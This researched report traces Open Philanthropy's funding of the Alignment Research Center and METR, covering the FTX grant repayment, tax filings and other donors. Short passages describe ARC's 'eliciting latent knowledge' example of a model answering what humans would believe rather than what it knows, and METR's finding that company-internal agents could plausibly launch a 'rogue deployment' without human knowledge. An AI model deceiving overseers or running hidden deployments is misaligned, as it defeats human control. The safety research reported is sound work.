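# Open Philanthropy's Funding of the Alignment Research Center and METR, 2022 to 2025

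## The funder, the two organisations and the order of events

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In 2022 it recommended two grants, of $265,000 and $1,250,000, to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that the computer scientist Paul Christiano had founded in 2021. ARC works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It also had a team, ARC Evals, that tested AI models for dangerous capabilities. At the end of 2023 that team began to become a separate nonprofit called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter").

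Open Philanthropy's list of its grants to ARC has only those two entries. METR's website does not name the funder among its supporters, though that list ends with "many others". This is a short record for a funder that, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), has worked on AI safety since 2015 and has helped its main donors give more than $4 billion across all causes. It is harder to establish why no further grants followed, and whether personal ties played any part, than to establish the grants themselves.

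### How Open Philanthropy made a grant

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and Asana. GiveWell (2017) dates Open Philanthropy's independence to June 2017, but the organisation stayed closely tied to Good Ventures, which supplied the money while Open Philanthropy's staff evaluated projects. Good Ventures has no full-time staff and relies on research by Open Philanthropy and GiveWell. In 2023 it paid out $575 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendations and about $4 million in other areas that interested the foundation.

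Open Philanthropy had no standard application form. A member of staff, often the programme officer for the field, first held a call of about an hour with the possible grantee and, if the idea looked promising, investigated the plans, the budget and the risks. This typically took one to three months, but could take a week or less if the grant was small or urgent, or if the staff knew the organisation well. The investigator then wrote up the case for senior leadership, and together they decided whether to give "conditional approval", often within a week or two. After some paperwork, Open Philanthropy formally recommended the grant to an outside partner such as Good Ventures, which ran its own legal checks and paid the grant. The investigator then checked in with the grantee, commonly every six months. Renewing a grant required a new investigation.

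The paying partner could legally refuse a grant but almost never did. Of the more than 3,500 grants that Open Philanthropy had formally recommended, over 99.5% went through, and most of the others were dropped at the grantee's request. In practice, then, Open Philanthropy's staff decided whether to fund ARC, and their reasons went into an internal write-up. The funder explains in Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far* that a programme officer could make up to 10% of grants on a "discretionary" basis, with a much shorter approval process and only basic checks for risk to Open Philanthropy. The public pages on the ARC grants do not show which process was used.

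Both grants were for general support, as Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* records for the larger one. Because general support is not tied to a particular project, ARC's leadership decided how much of the money went to theory and how much, if any, to testing models.

### ARC's two lines of work

ARC began with theoretical research. Christiano (2021), in *Announcing the alignment research center*, presented it as a nonprofit for "intent alignment research". He had previously run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. According to Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring!*, ARC's researchers in early 2022 were Christiano and Mark Xu, and it hoped to add one or two more. Their central problem was "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. According to *ARC's first technical report*, the difficulty lies in mapping between an AI's model of the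 world and a human's.

ARC's example is an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. The system can predict what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions, and people choose the actions whose predicted video looks good. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and props a photograph of it in front of the lens. The video looks fine, but the system had to work out what the thief would do in order to predict it, so its internal computations may contain the information that the diamond is gone. ELK is the problem of training the system to answer "Is the diamond still there?" from that information. The obvious method is to reward the answers that people judge to be right, but people judge from the video. As long as the video is accurate, a system that gives whatever answer a human viewer would believe earns the same reward as one that answers from its internal information.

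ARC was dissatisfied with a training method if it could find one plausible story about how the method could eventually fail. This let its researchers reject most methods without building anything. By the time of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a public call for solutions, they had found such a story for every training strategy they had thought of. ARC acknowledges that this approach may miss strategies that would work on the models people really build.

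The evaluations team, led by Beth Barnes, did much more practical work. It gave language models realistic tasks to carry out as agents, programs that take a series of steps towards a goal, and looked at how far they got. The team seems to have started during 2022, since the early-2022 job advertisement describes a theory organisation and METR calls 2023 its first full year of operation. An entry of 17 March 2023 in METR's *Research* covers ARC's evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center*, a summary of ARC's tax filings, describes that year's work more fully. It lists a first method for evaluating agents, "exploratory" tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models before their release, and a framework for preventing harm that had won support in industry and among policy people. The framework was most likely the responsible scaling policy, under which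 a developer ties its safeguards to its models' measured capabilities.

Some people mistook the tests of GPT-4 and Claude for audits. On 30 May 2024 Beth Barnes posted a correction, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. She wrote that METR had not audited either model, and that the work had been "informal pilots of what an audit might involve", or research collaborations. The team had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally committed to considering the findings when deciding whether to release a model, and the team had lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs. METR's priority was the science of evaluation, including protocols that governments, companies' internal teams or other outside groups could use. Any of the early funding that reached ARC Evals therefore paid for working out how to test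 models, and should not be counted as money for oversight of OpenAI or Anthropic.

METR has since widened its research from what AI agents can do to whether they might act against human intentions and whether anyone would notice. It studies the most advanced agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge.

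ARC went back to theoretical research. Christiano moved in 2024 to the US AI Safety Institute, where his job as head of AI safety was to design and run tests of frontier models, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*. He returned as ARC's executive director in 2026 and has also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. ARC now looks for mechanistic explanations of how a neural network's internal workings produce its behaviour. These explanations should be good enough to predict the behaviour without simply running the network and counting the results. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that the plan is to explain why a model behaves as it does in training, use the explanation to predict what it will do in new situations, and then train against any bad behaviour predicted. He gives ARC roughly a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work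 obsolete.

### The order of events

The FTX Future Fund was the grantmaking programme of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business. It launched in February 2022 and lasted nine months. The fund's team announced its resignation on 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, according to a Reuters report relayed by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023). ARC had accepted $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier that year, and promised to return it in a statement titled *Funding from FTX* (Alignment Research Center, 2022).

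| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2021 | Christiano announces ARC | Christiano |
| March 2022 | Open Philanthropy's first grant to ARC, $265,000 | Good Ventures for the date |
| 2022, before the FTX collapse | FTX Foundation grant to ARC, $1.25 million | Alignment Research Center |
| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy | ABI |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy's second grant to ARC, $1,250,000 over two years | Good Ventures |
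| 19 September 2023 | ARC Evals announces that it will leave ARC | METR's *Updates* |
| 4 December 2023 | ARC Evals takes the name METR and announces its move to a standalone nonprofit | METR |
| 2024 | Christiano becomes head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute | NIST for the post |
| 2024 | ARC returns the FTX grant, less legal and administrative expenses | Alignment Research Center |
| 18 November 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving | Coefficient Giving |

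The order of events is hardest to establish in November 2022, when FTX collapsed and ARC was awarded the larger grant. Good Ventures dates its awards only to the month, so the grant may have come just before the collapse or just after. Open Philanthropy's usual pace suggests that staff were already looking at ARC before the collapse, but they had funded ARC in March, and a week could be enough to approve a grant to an organisation they knew well. The date alone doesn't show whether anyone meant the grant to replace the FTX money.

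The separation of ARC Evals from ARC was also less clear-cut than the two dated announcements suggest. ARC's tax return for 2023 still lists the evaluation project as one of ARC's own programmes, and in April 2024 Emma Abele became METR's executive director and Barnes moved to head of research.

The November 2022 grant had a two-year term, so it would have run out around November 2024. By then the evaluations team and Christiano had both left the Alignment Research Center. If Open Philanthropy's staff considered a renewal at that point, they were looking at a rather different organisation from the one they had funded. That could be enough to explain the lack of a third grant, though it doesn't rule out a more dramatic reason.

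### What the records can show

A grant page is good evidence that an award was made, how large it was and broadly what it was for, but poor evidence of why it was made. Open Philanthropy's page on the $265,000 grant has three sentences, covering the amount, ARC's line of work and the focus area, and includes nothing from the investigator's internal case for the grant. A missing page is even weaker evidence that no funding was given. Good Ventures says that the grants it makes on Open Philanthropy's advice "generally" appear in both organisations' databases, so there may be exceptions, and money can also reach a charity through an intermediary that pools gifts from several donors.

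Tax returns are more complete but take longer to appear. A US nonprofit reports its income, spending, officers and programmes each year on Form 990. ARC's return for 2023 gives revenue of about $10.0 million and spending of about $6.3 million, and the tax authority received it in November 2024, nearly eleven months after the year had ended. The public copy of a charity's return normally leaves out donors' names, so an outsider has to look for a gift in the giver's own filing or grants database. Even then, the purpose is described in only a few words, which can vary between sources. Good Ventures' grant page lists $1,250,000 as general support, while Cause IQ's summary describes the same grant as "Research Related To AI Alignment". These records can show who paid and how much, but not what a donor hoped for or why another donor chose not to give.

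A reader who wants to know why a grant was or wasn't made has to turn to policies and personal accounts. A conflict-of-interest policy sets out what staff should do when a friend, a spouse or a former employer asks for money, but it doesn't prove that anyone followed it in a particular case. Personal accounts come closest to giving reasons, but they need the most care. Someone who explains years later why a grant never happened may have sat in on the decision or may be repeating what a colleague told them, and a reader may not be able to tell which from a forum comment.

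## What the grant pages show, and how ARC returned its FTX money

Open Philanthropy's two grants to ARC total $1,515,000, and more than four-fifths of that came in the second. The second grant covers two years, but the March page lists no term for the first, so it is hard to tell how much Open Philanthropy raised its yearly support.

The March page describes ARC as developing alignment strategies that industry could adopt "today" and that would scale to future machine learning systems. The November page is nearly the same, describing research on aligning AI with human interests, with a focus on techniques that would suit existing systems and "effectively scale up to future systems". Neither page mentions testing models for dangerous capabilities, although Barnes's team had probably started work by November. General support left ARC free to spend some of the money on that team. Open Philanthropy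 may therefore well have helped to pay for what became METR, but the pages contain no evidence that it intended to.

They also lack an investigator's name, an argument for the grant and any reference to FTX. Some of this is normal. Open Philanthropy used to publish an in-depth write-up of most grants, but it stopped doing so by default in September 2016, according to its *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant*. Its *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* describes the later procedure, in which the communications team drafted the text and the investigator reviewed and approved it. The investigator could then choose to send it to the grantee, who sometimes suggested corrections. The two descriptions of ARC are therefore summaries that the investigator approved. Some pages do name investigators, such as the one for a $50,000 grant to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future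 of AI, which credits Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra. The difference may be only a change of format, but without a name an outsider can't check whether the investigator had personal ties to ARC.

### The search for later grants

On 17 November 2025, the day before Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving, its list of grants to ARC still had only the two from 2022. Web searches for grants from Coefficient Giving found no later award to ARC and none to METR at any date. These searches are less reliable than checking every row of the current database, and Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* reports more than 570 grants from its AI fund alone.

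Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says the databases hold the "vast majority" of grants, usually within a few months of the award. The funder makes rare exceptions where publicity could put a grantee at risk or make its work much less effective, for instance in a sensitive political setting. Open Philanthropy also said in its older policy that some grantees ask for privacy. These reasons don't fit ARC very well, since it does theoretical research and its first two grants are already public. They fit METR slightly better because it deals with governments and AI companies, but METR publishes a list of funders and would have little obvious reason to hide this one. An ordinary delay can't explain why a grant from 2023 or 2024 would still be missing in November 2025, though it could explain a missing grant from the autumn of 2026.

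Payments can also go unnoticed for more ordinary reasons. The funder sometimes groups similar grants under one entry and publishes only some of its contracts, so a payment to METR for a particular piece of research might never appear. A grant can also pass through another organisation, as the AI Impacts money did through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from August 2026, counts 226 public AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, worth about $400 million, and lists the total for nonpublic grants as unknown. A large, ordinary grant to ARC or METR in the three years after 2022 would almost certainly have shown up by now, but a small, recent or indirect one might not have.

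### The FTX grant and its return

ARC's own statement establishes that it received an FTX grant, but the grant is missing from a public list. In June 2022 the FTX Future Fund reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and linked to pages with the public ones. *FTX grants*, a saved copy of the public entries dated July 2022, has 112 of them, and none is to ARC. It does include $100,000 for a student competition on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that ARC had posed. ARC's grant may have come later in the year, the fund may have chosen not to list it, or another part of the FTX Foundation may have paid it.

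When the Future Fund's staff resigned, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that funded it. They expected the fund to break many of its promises to grantees. ARC's problem was instead that it already had the fund's money.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that the $1.25 million "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It had not spent "most of" the grant, which implies that it had spent some, but it intended to return the full amount to them. Finding a responsible way to do so might take some time, depending on how the bankruptcy went, and ARC said it would set the money aside until then. It added that it might change its decision if unexpected revelations changed the situation, for example if customers and creditors were "unexpectedly made whole".

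Holding the money matched the advice grantees were getting. CoinDesk (2023) reported in an opinion column that Molly Kovite, who managed legal operations at Open Philanthropy, suggested that grantees avoid spending FTX money if they could, because FTX's liquidators would probably ask for it back. A grantee who paid the wrong party too early also risked having to pay again. FTX's debtors, the bankrupt companies under new management, later offered a procedure for voluntary returns. In the comments on *Process for Returning FTX Funds Announced*, one commenter agreed with Kovite that anyone using the procedure would want a bankruptcy lawyer.

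ARC's condition for keeping the money was then nearly met. In February 2024, *FTX expects to return all customer money; clawbacks may go away* (Samin, 2024) relayed a New York Times report that customers might be repaid in full. Clawbacks are legal demands that a bankrupt company's estate makes to recover money the company paid out before it failed. If customers were repaid in full, the estate might have had less reason to pursue charities.

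ARC returned the grant that year anyway. Its 2024 update doesn't give the month, so ARC may have paid before the news came out. It may also have decided that an expectation of repayment was not enough, particularly as its condition covered creditors as well as customers. ARC deducted "legal and administrative expenses" of an unstated amount, so the estate received somewhat less than $1.25 million. This was a little short of the original promise, but without the deduction ARC would have had to cover those expenses with other donors' money.

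### Whether ARC's case was easy

ARC called its decision "particularly straightforward" because it still had most of the money and had "other supporters happy to fill our funding gap". It thought the moral question was more complex for organisations that had poorer fundraising prospects and had already spent their grants, especially on projects they would not have started without FTX.

Some critics wanted every grantee to repay. The CoinDesk column agreed, and called it depressing that people were discussing how to sequester the money rather than how to return it. The argument is that if FTX gave away its customers' deposits, the customers still have a claim to them, even if a charity acted in good faith or spent the money well. On this view ARC was right to return its grant, though perhaps too slow, and its two reasons were irrelevant because they only made repayment easier. The view is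 much harder to accept in the case of a researcher who had already lived on a grant for a year, because repayment would move the loss from one innocent person to another. It also assumes that the money belonged to the customers, which a grantee could not easily establish in November 2022 for a payment made months before.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, argued nearly the reverse the day after FTX filed for bankruptcy. In *IMPCO, don't injure yourself by returning FTXFF money* (2022), he compared grantees to the company that had supplied FTX's electricity. He argued that nobody expects that company to refund FTX's payments, and he saw no reason to hold people in the charitable sector to a harsher standard, especially if repaying would cause them hardship. Miami had sold FTX the naming rights to a sports arena for $135 million, and he was sure the city would not give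 all of it back.

Yudkowsky applied this to future work as well as finished work, so by his standard ARC could have kept even its unspent money. But he accepted one argument for repayment as "completely valid". FTX's leaders had claimed to be making money in order to do good, and if grantees returned it, the next person tempted to cheat for a good cause would expect less good to come of it. He would leave such repayment to grantees who could afford it, as ARC could.

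The comparison with a utility seems weakest for a grant like ARC's. FTX had used the electricity it bought, but it had bought nothing comparable from ARC, which still had most of the money and could pay for its research in other ways. ARC's distinction between spent and unspent money is therefore reasonable in its own case, though an organisation with several donors has some freedom to decide whose money it has spent first. ARC's second reason probably matters more, because a charity with other willing donors can give up a grant without abandoning its staff or plans, even if it has already spent the original money.

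*FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, a post on the blog Aceso Under Glass, is an individual grantee's account of reaching a similar conclusion about a much smaller grant. The grantee had received $33,000 and spent all but about a fifth of it on legitimate work. The legal obligation to return the remainder had expired in 2024, but the grantee judged that keeping it was morally indefensible and favoured sending it to the victims through the estate, or else donating it elsewhere. ARC went further by promising to return its whole grant.

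Larger institutions also agreed to return their FTX money, though under more pressure than ARC, which had announced its intention in 2022, apparently without waiting for a demand. Stanford University had received about $5.5 million from the FTX Foundation and related companies, largely for pandemic research. After talks with the debtors' lawyers, it agreed to return the gifts "in their entirety", according to Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*. Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed several effective altruism projects, settled with the estate for $26,786,503. This equalled everything the two charities had received from FTX in 2022, according to a statement quoted by Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure. A commenter on the American settlement pointed out that the estate had in effect given up on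 about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019, so "full" repayment depended partly on which years the parties agreed to count.

Lightcone was the kind of case that ARC had called more complex. Habryka writes that Lightcone had spent its FTX money or committed it in contracts by the time the fraud became clear, and that it had run out of money completely by early 2023. It asked its two largest funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined to give any for that purpose, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover existing liabilities. Habryka says that Lightcone would probably have returned the funds proactively if it had been able to. He had a stake in the dispute because the FTX estate was suing Lightcone, but his account fits ARC's point that a grantee's choices depended heavily on its other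 donors.

### Two grants of the same size

Open Philanthropy made its second grant to ARC in the month FTX collapsed, for exactly the amount ARC had promised to give back. The natural guess is that Open Philanthropy was one of the "other supporters" and that the grant replaced the FTX money.

Open Philanthropy's announcements from that month make this more plausible. It invited applications from Future Fund grantees in its focus areas, including AI risk, and specifically from those who had received money but wanted to set it aside for creditors or depositors. ARC was in that position, though Open Philanthropy warned applicants not to assume that it would agree. It had also paused most of its longtermist grantmaking (grants aimed at humanity's long-run future), but would still honour existing commitments, consider urgent requests and provide money that core grantees needed to avoid costly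 disruption. If staff approved ARC's grant after the pause began, they presumably used one of these exceptions, and a sudden $1.25 million gap in ARC's budget would have been a good reason to.

The grant page doesn't mention FTX, but that is only weak evidence against the idea that the grant was relief. Open Philanthropy explains on its page about $753,162 in career-transition support for former Future Fund grantees that other recipients under the same programme, such as organisations, appear on other pages. A relief grant to ARC could therefore look like any other general-support grant.

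The November award may also have been an ordinary renewal. Open Philanthropy presents it on the grant page as following its March support, and staff may have settled the amount before anyone knew that FTX was in trouble. The two funders might also have agreed earlier in the year to give ARC equal shares of a budget, which would explain why the amounts match. ARC's income of about $10 million in 2023 suggests that it had other donors to turn to as well. Given the matching amounts, replacement is perhaps the most likely single explanation, but it remains a guess, because no document found so far shows that Open Philanthropy meant its second grant to replace the FTX money.

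ARC received $1.25 million from FTX and the same amount from Open Philanthropy's larger grant, and it returned the FTX money, less expenses. Whatever Open Philanthropy intended, its grant left ARC with roughly the money it would have had if FTX had survived and Open Philanthropy had given nothing that November.

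## What tax filings and other donors' records show about who paid for METR

Open Philanthropy's two grants made up about 7.5% of the roughly $20.2 million in income that ARC reported from its founding in 2021 to the end of 2024. At least one other donor seems to have given considerably more, and several donors gave specifically to the evaluations team.

### ARC's income and spending

ARC's income grew about twentyfold between 2021 and 2023, then fell by almost half in the year METR left. Grantable, a fundraising website that republishes data from tax returns, has the figures for 2021, 2023 and 2024. Intellispect, a similar site, has those for 2022.

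| Year | Income | Spending | Total assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $475,650 | $153,352 | $323,598 |
| 2022 | $4,466,022 | $1,425,170 | $4,716,204 |
| 2023 | $10,043,597 | $6,272,135 | $7,411,763 |
| 2024 | $5,219,369 | $9,054,183 | $3,691,533 |

Much of the growth in spending probably went to testing models. In its 2022 return, ARC described the evaluations project as new that year and listed six hires for it, when ARC had only eight employees. By 2023 ARC had 28 employees, according to Cause IQ, but it reported hiring only two people for its theory programme that year.

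According to Granted AI, another site built on tax data, Good Ventures reported the larger of Open Philanthropy's two grants, $1,250,000, as a 2023 grant. If ARC counted it in the same year, the grant made up about 12% of ARC's 2023 income of $10,043,597.

A two-year grant can fall entirely in one year because the term is the period the money is meant to cover, and the funder can still pay everything at the start. Even when a funder pays in instalments, US accounting rules generally require a charity to record an unconditional promise as income when the donor makes it. ARC's balance sheet for the end of 2022 lists no pledges or grants receivable, so ARC had apparently not yet counted any money that Good Ventures still owed it, which is consistent with the 2023 date. Spread evenly over two years, the grant would be $625,000 a year, or about 6% of ARC's income in 2023.

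The same balance sheet has an unexplained $1,250,000 under "other liabilities". This is most likely the FTX grant, which ARC had promised to set aside. It could also be the Good Ventures grant, which was for the same amount, since a charity can record money it receives early as a liability.

The $1.25 million ARC owed from FTX seems to have been off its books as a liability by the end of 2023, though ARC didn't return the money until 2024. ARC's net assets at the end of 2022 plus its 2023 surplus come to about $7.13 million. Its total assets were $7.41 million, which implies only about $277,000 of liabilities. ARC may have moved the $1.25 million into income in 2023 and recorded the repayment as an expense a year later. If so, it raised closer to $8.8 million than $10 million in 2023, and Good Ventures' share was about 14%.

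### The donors to ARC Evals in 2023

Four records from around 2023 name the evaluations team as the intended recipient. They add up to $6,714,000, but that total counts nearly half of the money twice.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists the largest figure, $3,247,000. The fund recommends grants for donors to make. The donors in this round were Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI and other technologies. Six "recommenders" each estimated the value of giving successive amounts of money to each applicant. An algorithm then cycled through the recommenders, allocating money according to each one's valuations in turn. The donors decided how far to defer to each recommender and could adjust the final amounts.

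ARC Evals received the largest recommendation in the round. But the fund warns that its process tends to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and that the results don't represent the group's average opinion. The size of the award is therefore good evidence that at least one recommender thought very highly of the team, but weaker evidence that all six did.

The Future of Life Institute separately lists $1,401,000 for the team, and Intellispect's *Founders Pledge Inc* lists $1,846,000 from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs donate. The two amounts total exactly $3,247,000. The Future of Life Institute was one of the round's two donors, so the Founders Pledge payment is almost certainly Tallinn's share.

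An earlier grant supports this reading. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* includes $2,179,000 from Tallinn for ARC's general support. Kindora, which also republishes tax data, lists a grant of the same amount from Founders Pledge to ARC. If both payments were Tallinn's, he gave ARC about $4 million, more than two and a half times what Open Philanthropy gave.

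The fourth record is of a $220,000 grant in August 2023 from the Longtermism Fund (2023), a pooled fund. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, recommends the fund's grants. This money is separate from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round, so the best estimate of the team's total is $3,467,000.

That total mixes payments with recommendations. The $1,846,000 from Founders Pledge comes from the payer's tax filing, and the Longtermism Fund's figure comes from its grants report. The Future of Life Institute labels its figure "amount recommended", and the Survival and Flourishing Fund cautions that some recommended grants might not happen for logistical reasons. There is no particular reason to think either of these donors failed to pay, but the evidence for $1,621,000 of the total is a little weaker.

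Cause IQ also lists a $1.5 million grant from the American arm of Effective Ventures for ARC's general support. Adding it to the total would be risky because it wasn't restricted to evaluations. Effective Ventures also housed several projects that made grants, so the $1.5 million might include the Longtermism Fund's $220,000.

In 2023, donors earmarked nearly three times as much for ARC Evals as Open Philanthropy gave to all of ARC in its larger grant. The team could probably have operated without Open Philanthropy's money, although it might have been smaller or had to raise more elsewhere.

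### How ARC Evals became METR

Even before ARC Evals left ARC, it was "largely siloed from ARC's other work", according to an older version of METR's homepage. Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, advised it. Because the team had its own leader and donors, it could become a new organisation without changing its work very much.

In early 2024, soon after changing its name, METR said on its homepage that ARC had housed the project while it got started and that it was now becoming a "standalone non-profit". METR was still working with Anthropic and OpenAI, and described itself as a small team doing early-stage work. TIME reported in March 2024 that METR had 20 employees.

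The new legal entity was Model Evaluation and Threat Research, Inc. Its return for 2024, as summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, lists Adam Gleave, a co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, as a director. Christiano also served on METR's board and advised it, though METR now describes him as "no longer affiliated". He stayed on ARC's board in 2024, while Karnofsky, ARC's secretary and treasurer in 2022, no longer appears among its officers and directors.

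The two organisations took some months to separate their finances. A related organisation also paid six people listed on METR's 2024 return, including Barnes, about $458,000 in all. It was almost certainly ARC, because it paid one of the six, Kyle Scott, $94,127, the same amount ARC's return lists for him as its treasurer and secretary. Barnes and three of her colleagues each received 30% to 33% of their total pay from the two organisations that year from the related one. If their salaries were steady, they moved to METR's payroll around the end of April 2024, a few months after the December 2023 announcement from which public descriptions date METR's independence.

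### The $4.55 million transfer

ARC made one grant in 2024, of $4,553,935, which was about half of its spending that year. Kindora's data on ARC's filing lists the recipient as Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc and the purpose as "program spin-off". Impala, another grants database, also lists METR as the recipient. Kindora dates the grant to 2025, but the totals it shows with the grant match ARC's 2024 return, so the later date probably reflects when ARC filed.

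METR's accounts fit the 2024 date. It took in $13,639,155 that year and spent $8,234,524. The difference, $5,404,631, equals its net assets at the end of the year, which suggests that the new entity started 2024 with no net assets. If METR counted the transfer as a contribution, ARC supplied a third of its 2024 income.

Part of the $4.55 million could have been Open Philanthropy's money, but the public records don't show how much. ARC had received both gifts earmarked for the team and general support. The transfer was about $1.1 million larger than all the earmarked support found for 2023, and the team had presumably spent much of that support already. ARC therefore probably added other money, such as its general funds or newer gifts that donors had intended for METR.

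The amount of the transfer that came from Open Philanthropy depends on how ARC's general funds are divided. If all the money ARC ever received is treated as evenly mixed, about $340,000 of the transfer came from Open Philanthropy, which provided 7.5% of ARC's income. But it is just as reasonable to assume that ARC spent Open Philanthropy's grants on theorists' salaries before METR left, in which case none of the transfer came from those grants. The totals in ARC's tax returns are consistent with both assumptions.

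Even ARC's complete internal accounts might not settle whether the $1.25 million grant helped METR. Suppose ARC spent all of it on theory. Without the grant, ARC might have paid for that work from general donations, leaving less for METR, so the grant could have helped METR without METR receiving any of it. But another donor might have paid for the theory work instead, in which case the grant made little difference to METR. Deciding between these cases requires knowing what ARC and its donors would have done without the grant, which tax returns don't record.

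METR, too, could combine the transferred money with contributions from its new donors, so there is no way to match a particular salary or experiment in 2024 to a grant that ARC had received two years before.

### The Audacious Project

METR's largest known award came from a group outside its usual donors. The Audacious Project, an initiative at TED, the nonprofit best known for its conferences, brings philanthropists together to fund a few large projects each year. It raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and RAND, an American policy research institute. About $17 million of this was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), which leaves about $21 million for RAND.

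Canary develops tests for dangerous capabilities in AI systems, with METR covering how well systems can act as autonomous agents and RAND concentrating on how people might misuse them. METR's share of the funding was about twice what it spent in 2024. METR cannot have received it all that year, or at least cannot have counted it all as income, because its contributions from every source totaled $13.6 million, or about $9 million without ARC's transfer.

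The Audacious Project's funders include the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation, Emerson Collective and MacKenzie Scott. METR's announcement doesn't break down who paid for Canary, and it doesn't mention Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures.

Open Philanthropy did, however, give METR's partner in Canary, RAND, $10 million over three years for its work on the project in September 2025, according to a copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*. Trevor Levin, of Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, recommended the grant. RAND's *Canary* credits the Audacious Project with funding both partners and mentions further support from RAND's discretionary funds and other collaborations, but gives no indication that RAND passes money to METR.

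The RAND grant makes it much less plausible that doubts about testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities explain the missing METR grant. Open Philanthropy evidently thought this work was worth paying for, since it gave RAND more than six times as much for it as it had ever given ARC. If Open Philanthropy considered funding METR and decided not to, its reasons probably had more to do with METR's own situation than with doubts about the field. METR's existing $17 million could have been one reason, but RAND had a similar award and still received the grant.

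### METR's current donors

METR credits the Audacious Project with its first "institutional-scale" funding. Its current list of supporters also includes the Sijbrandij Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the LaCentra-Sumerlin Foundation, the Astralis Foundation and Expa.org. METR has also received government money from Britain's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Individual donors include Dylan Field, Geoff Ralston and people from the trading firm Jane Street.

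METR also thanks pooled funds, "such as those of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden", a German organisation that directs donations to charities. METR doesn't list who gave to these funds. Open Philanthropy's money could in principle have reached METR through one of them, much as the Longtermism Fund's donors had supported ARC Evals without appearing in ARC's records. Neither METR's list nor its tax summary shows whether this happened.

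Similarly, Dustin Moskovitz could support METR through the Survival and Flourishing Fund without Open Philanthropy recommending the grant. In 2025 the fund recommended $120,000 from Tallinn to METR, plus $428,000 that included a matching pledge, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*. A matching pledge normally pays out only to the extent that other donors give. In its 2026 round, the fund lists Moskovitz as a donor alongside Tallinn. For example, it recommended $207,000 from Tallinn and $155,000 from Moskovitz to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. Moskovitz's presence in the round is not evidence that he has supported METR this way.

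### Money from AI companies and their employees

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, but companies do give it free access to their models and large numbers of free tokens, the units in which they normally charge for use. METR uses these in its research and engineering as well as in its evaluations of those companies. This makes METR somewhat dependent on the companies it evaluates, since paying for the same access could be expensive.

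METR's rule on donations from AI companies' employees has become much stricter. In a *Quick takes* fundraising appeal that seems to date from 2025, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI labs. It excluded senior decision-makers and required that employees' donations make up less than half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave these donations as an example. The current rule, in METR's *Why donate?*, bars all donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies. The words "at the direction of" cover money that an employee asks a charitable fund or another intermediary to send.

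The change probably cost METR some potential income, because employees of AI companies are well paid and often interested in AI safety. Barnes had said in the same appeal that fundraising limited METR's hiring, since it competes for researchers with AI companies, whose pay was rising so fast. A commenter on the appeal thought that METR could manage without the usual donors from effective altruism, because the Audacious Project had shown that it could raise money elsewhere. The published rule covers the companies' employees but does not mention investors or employees' relatives, so it would not by itself stop METR from accepting a grant that Open Philanthropy recommended.

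## What policies and personal accounts say about conflicts of interest

Open Philanthropy's rules would not have barred a grant to METR either, or a third grant to ARC. Staff must manage their personal ties to a grantee, but the organisation can still fund it. The ties here were close, and at least one well-connected outsider has blamed them for the end of ARC's funding.

### How the policy works

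The public summary of Open Philanthropy's policy defines a conflict of interest as an "actual or perceived" clash between a person's private interests and their official duties. Its examples include an employee whose spouse is an executive at a grantee, and an employee who investigates a grant to a friend or romantic partner, or supervises the person investigating it.

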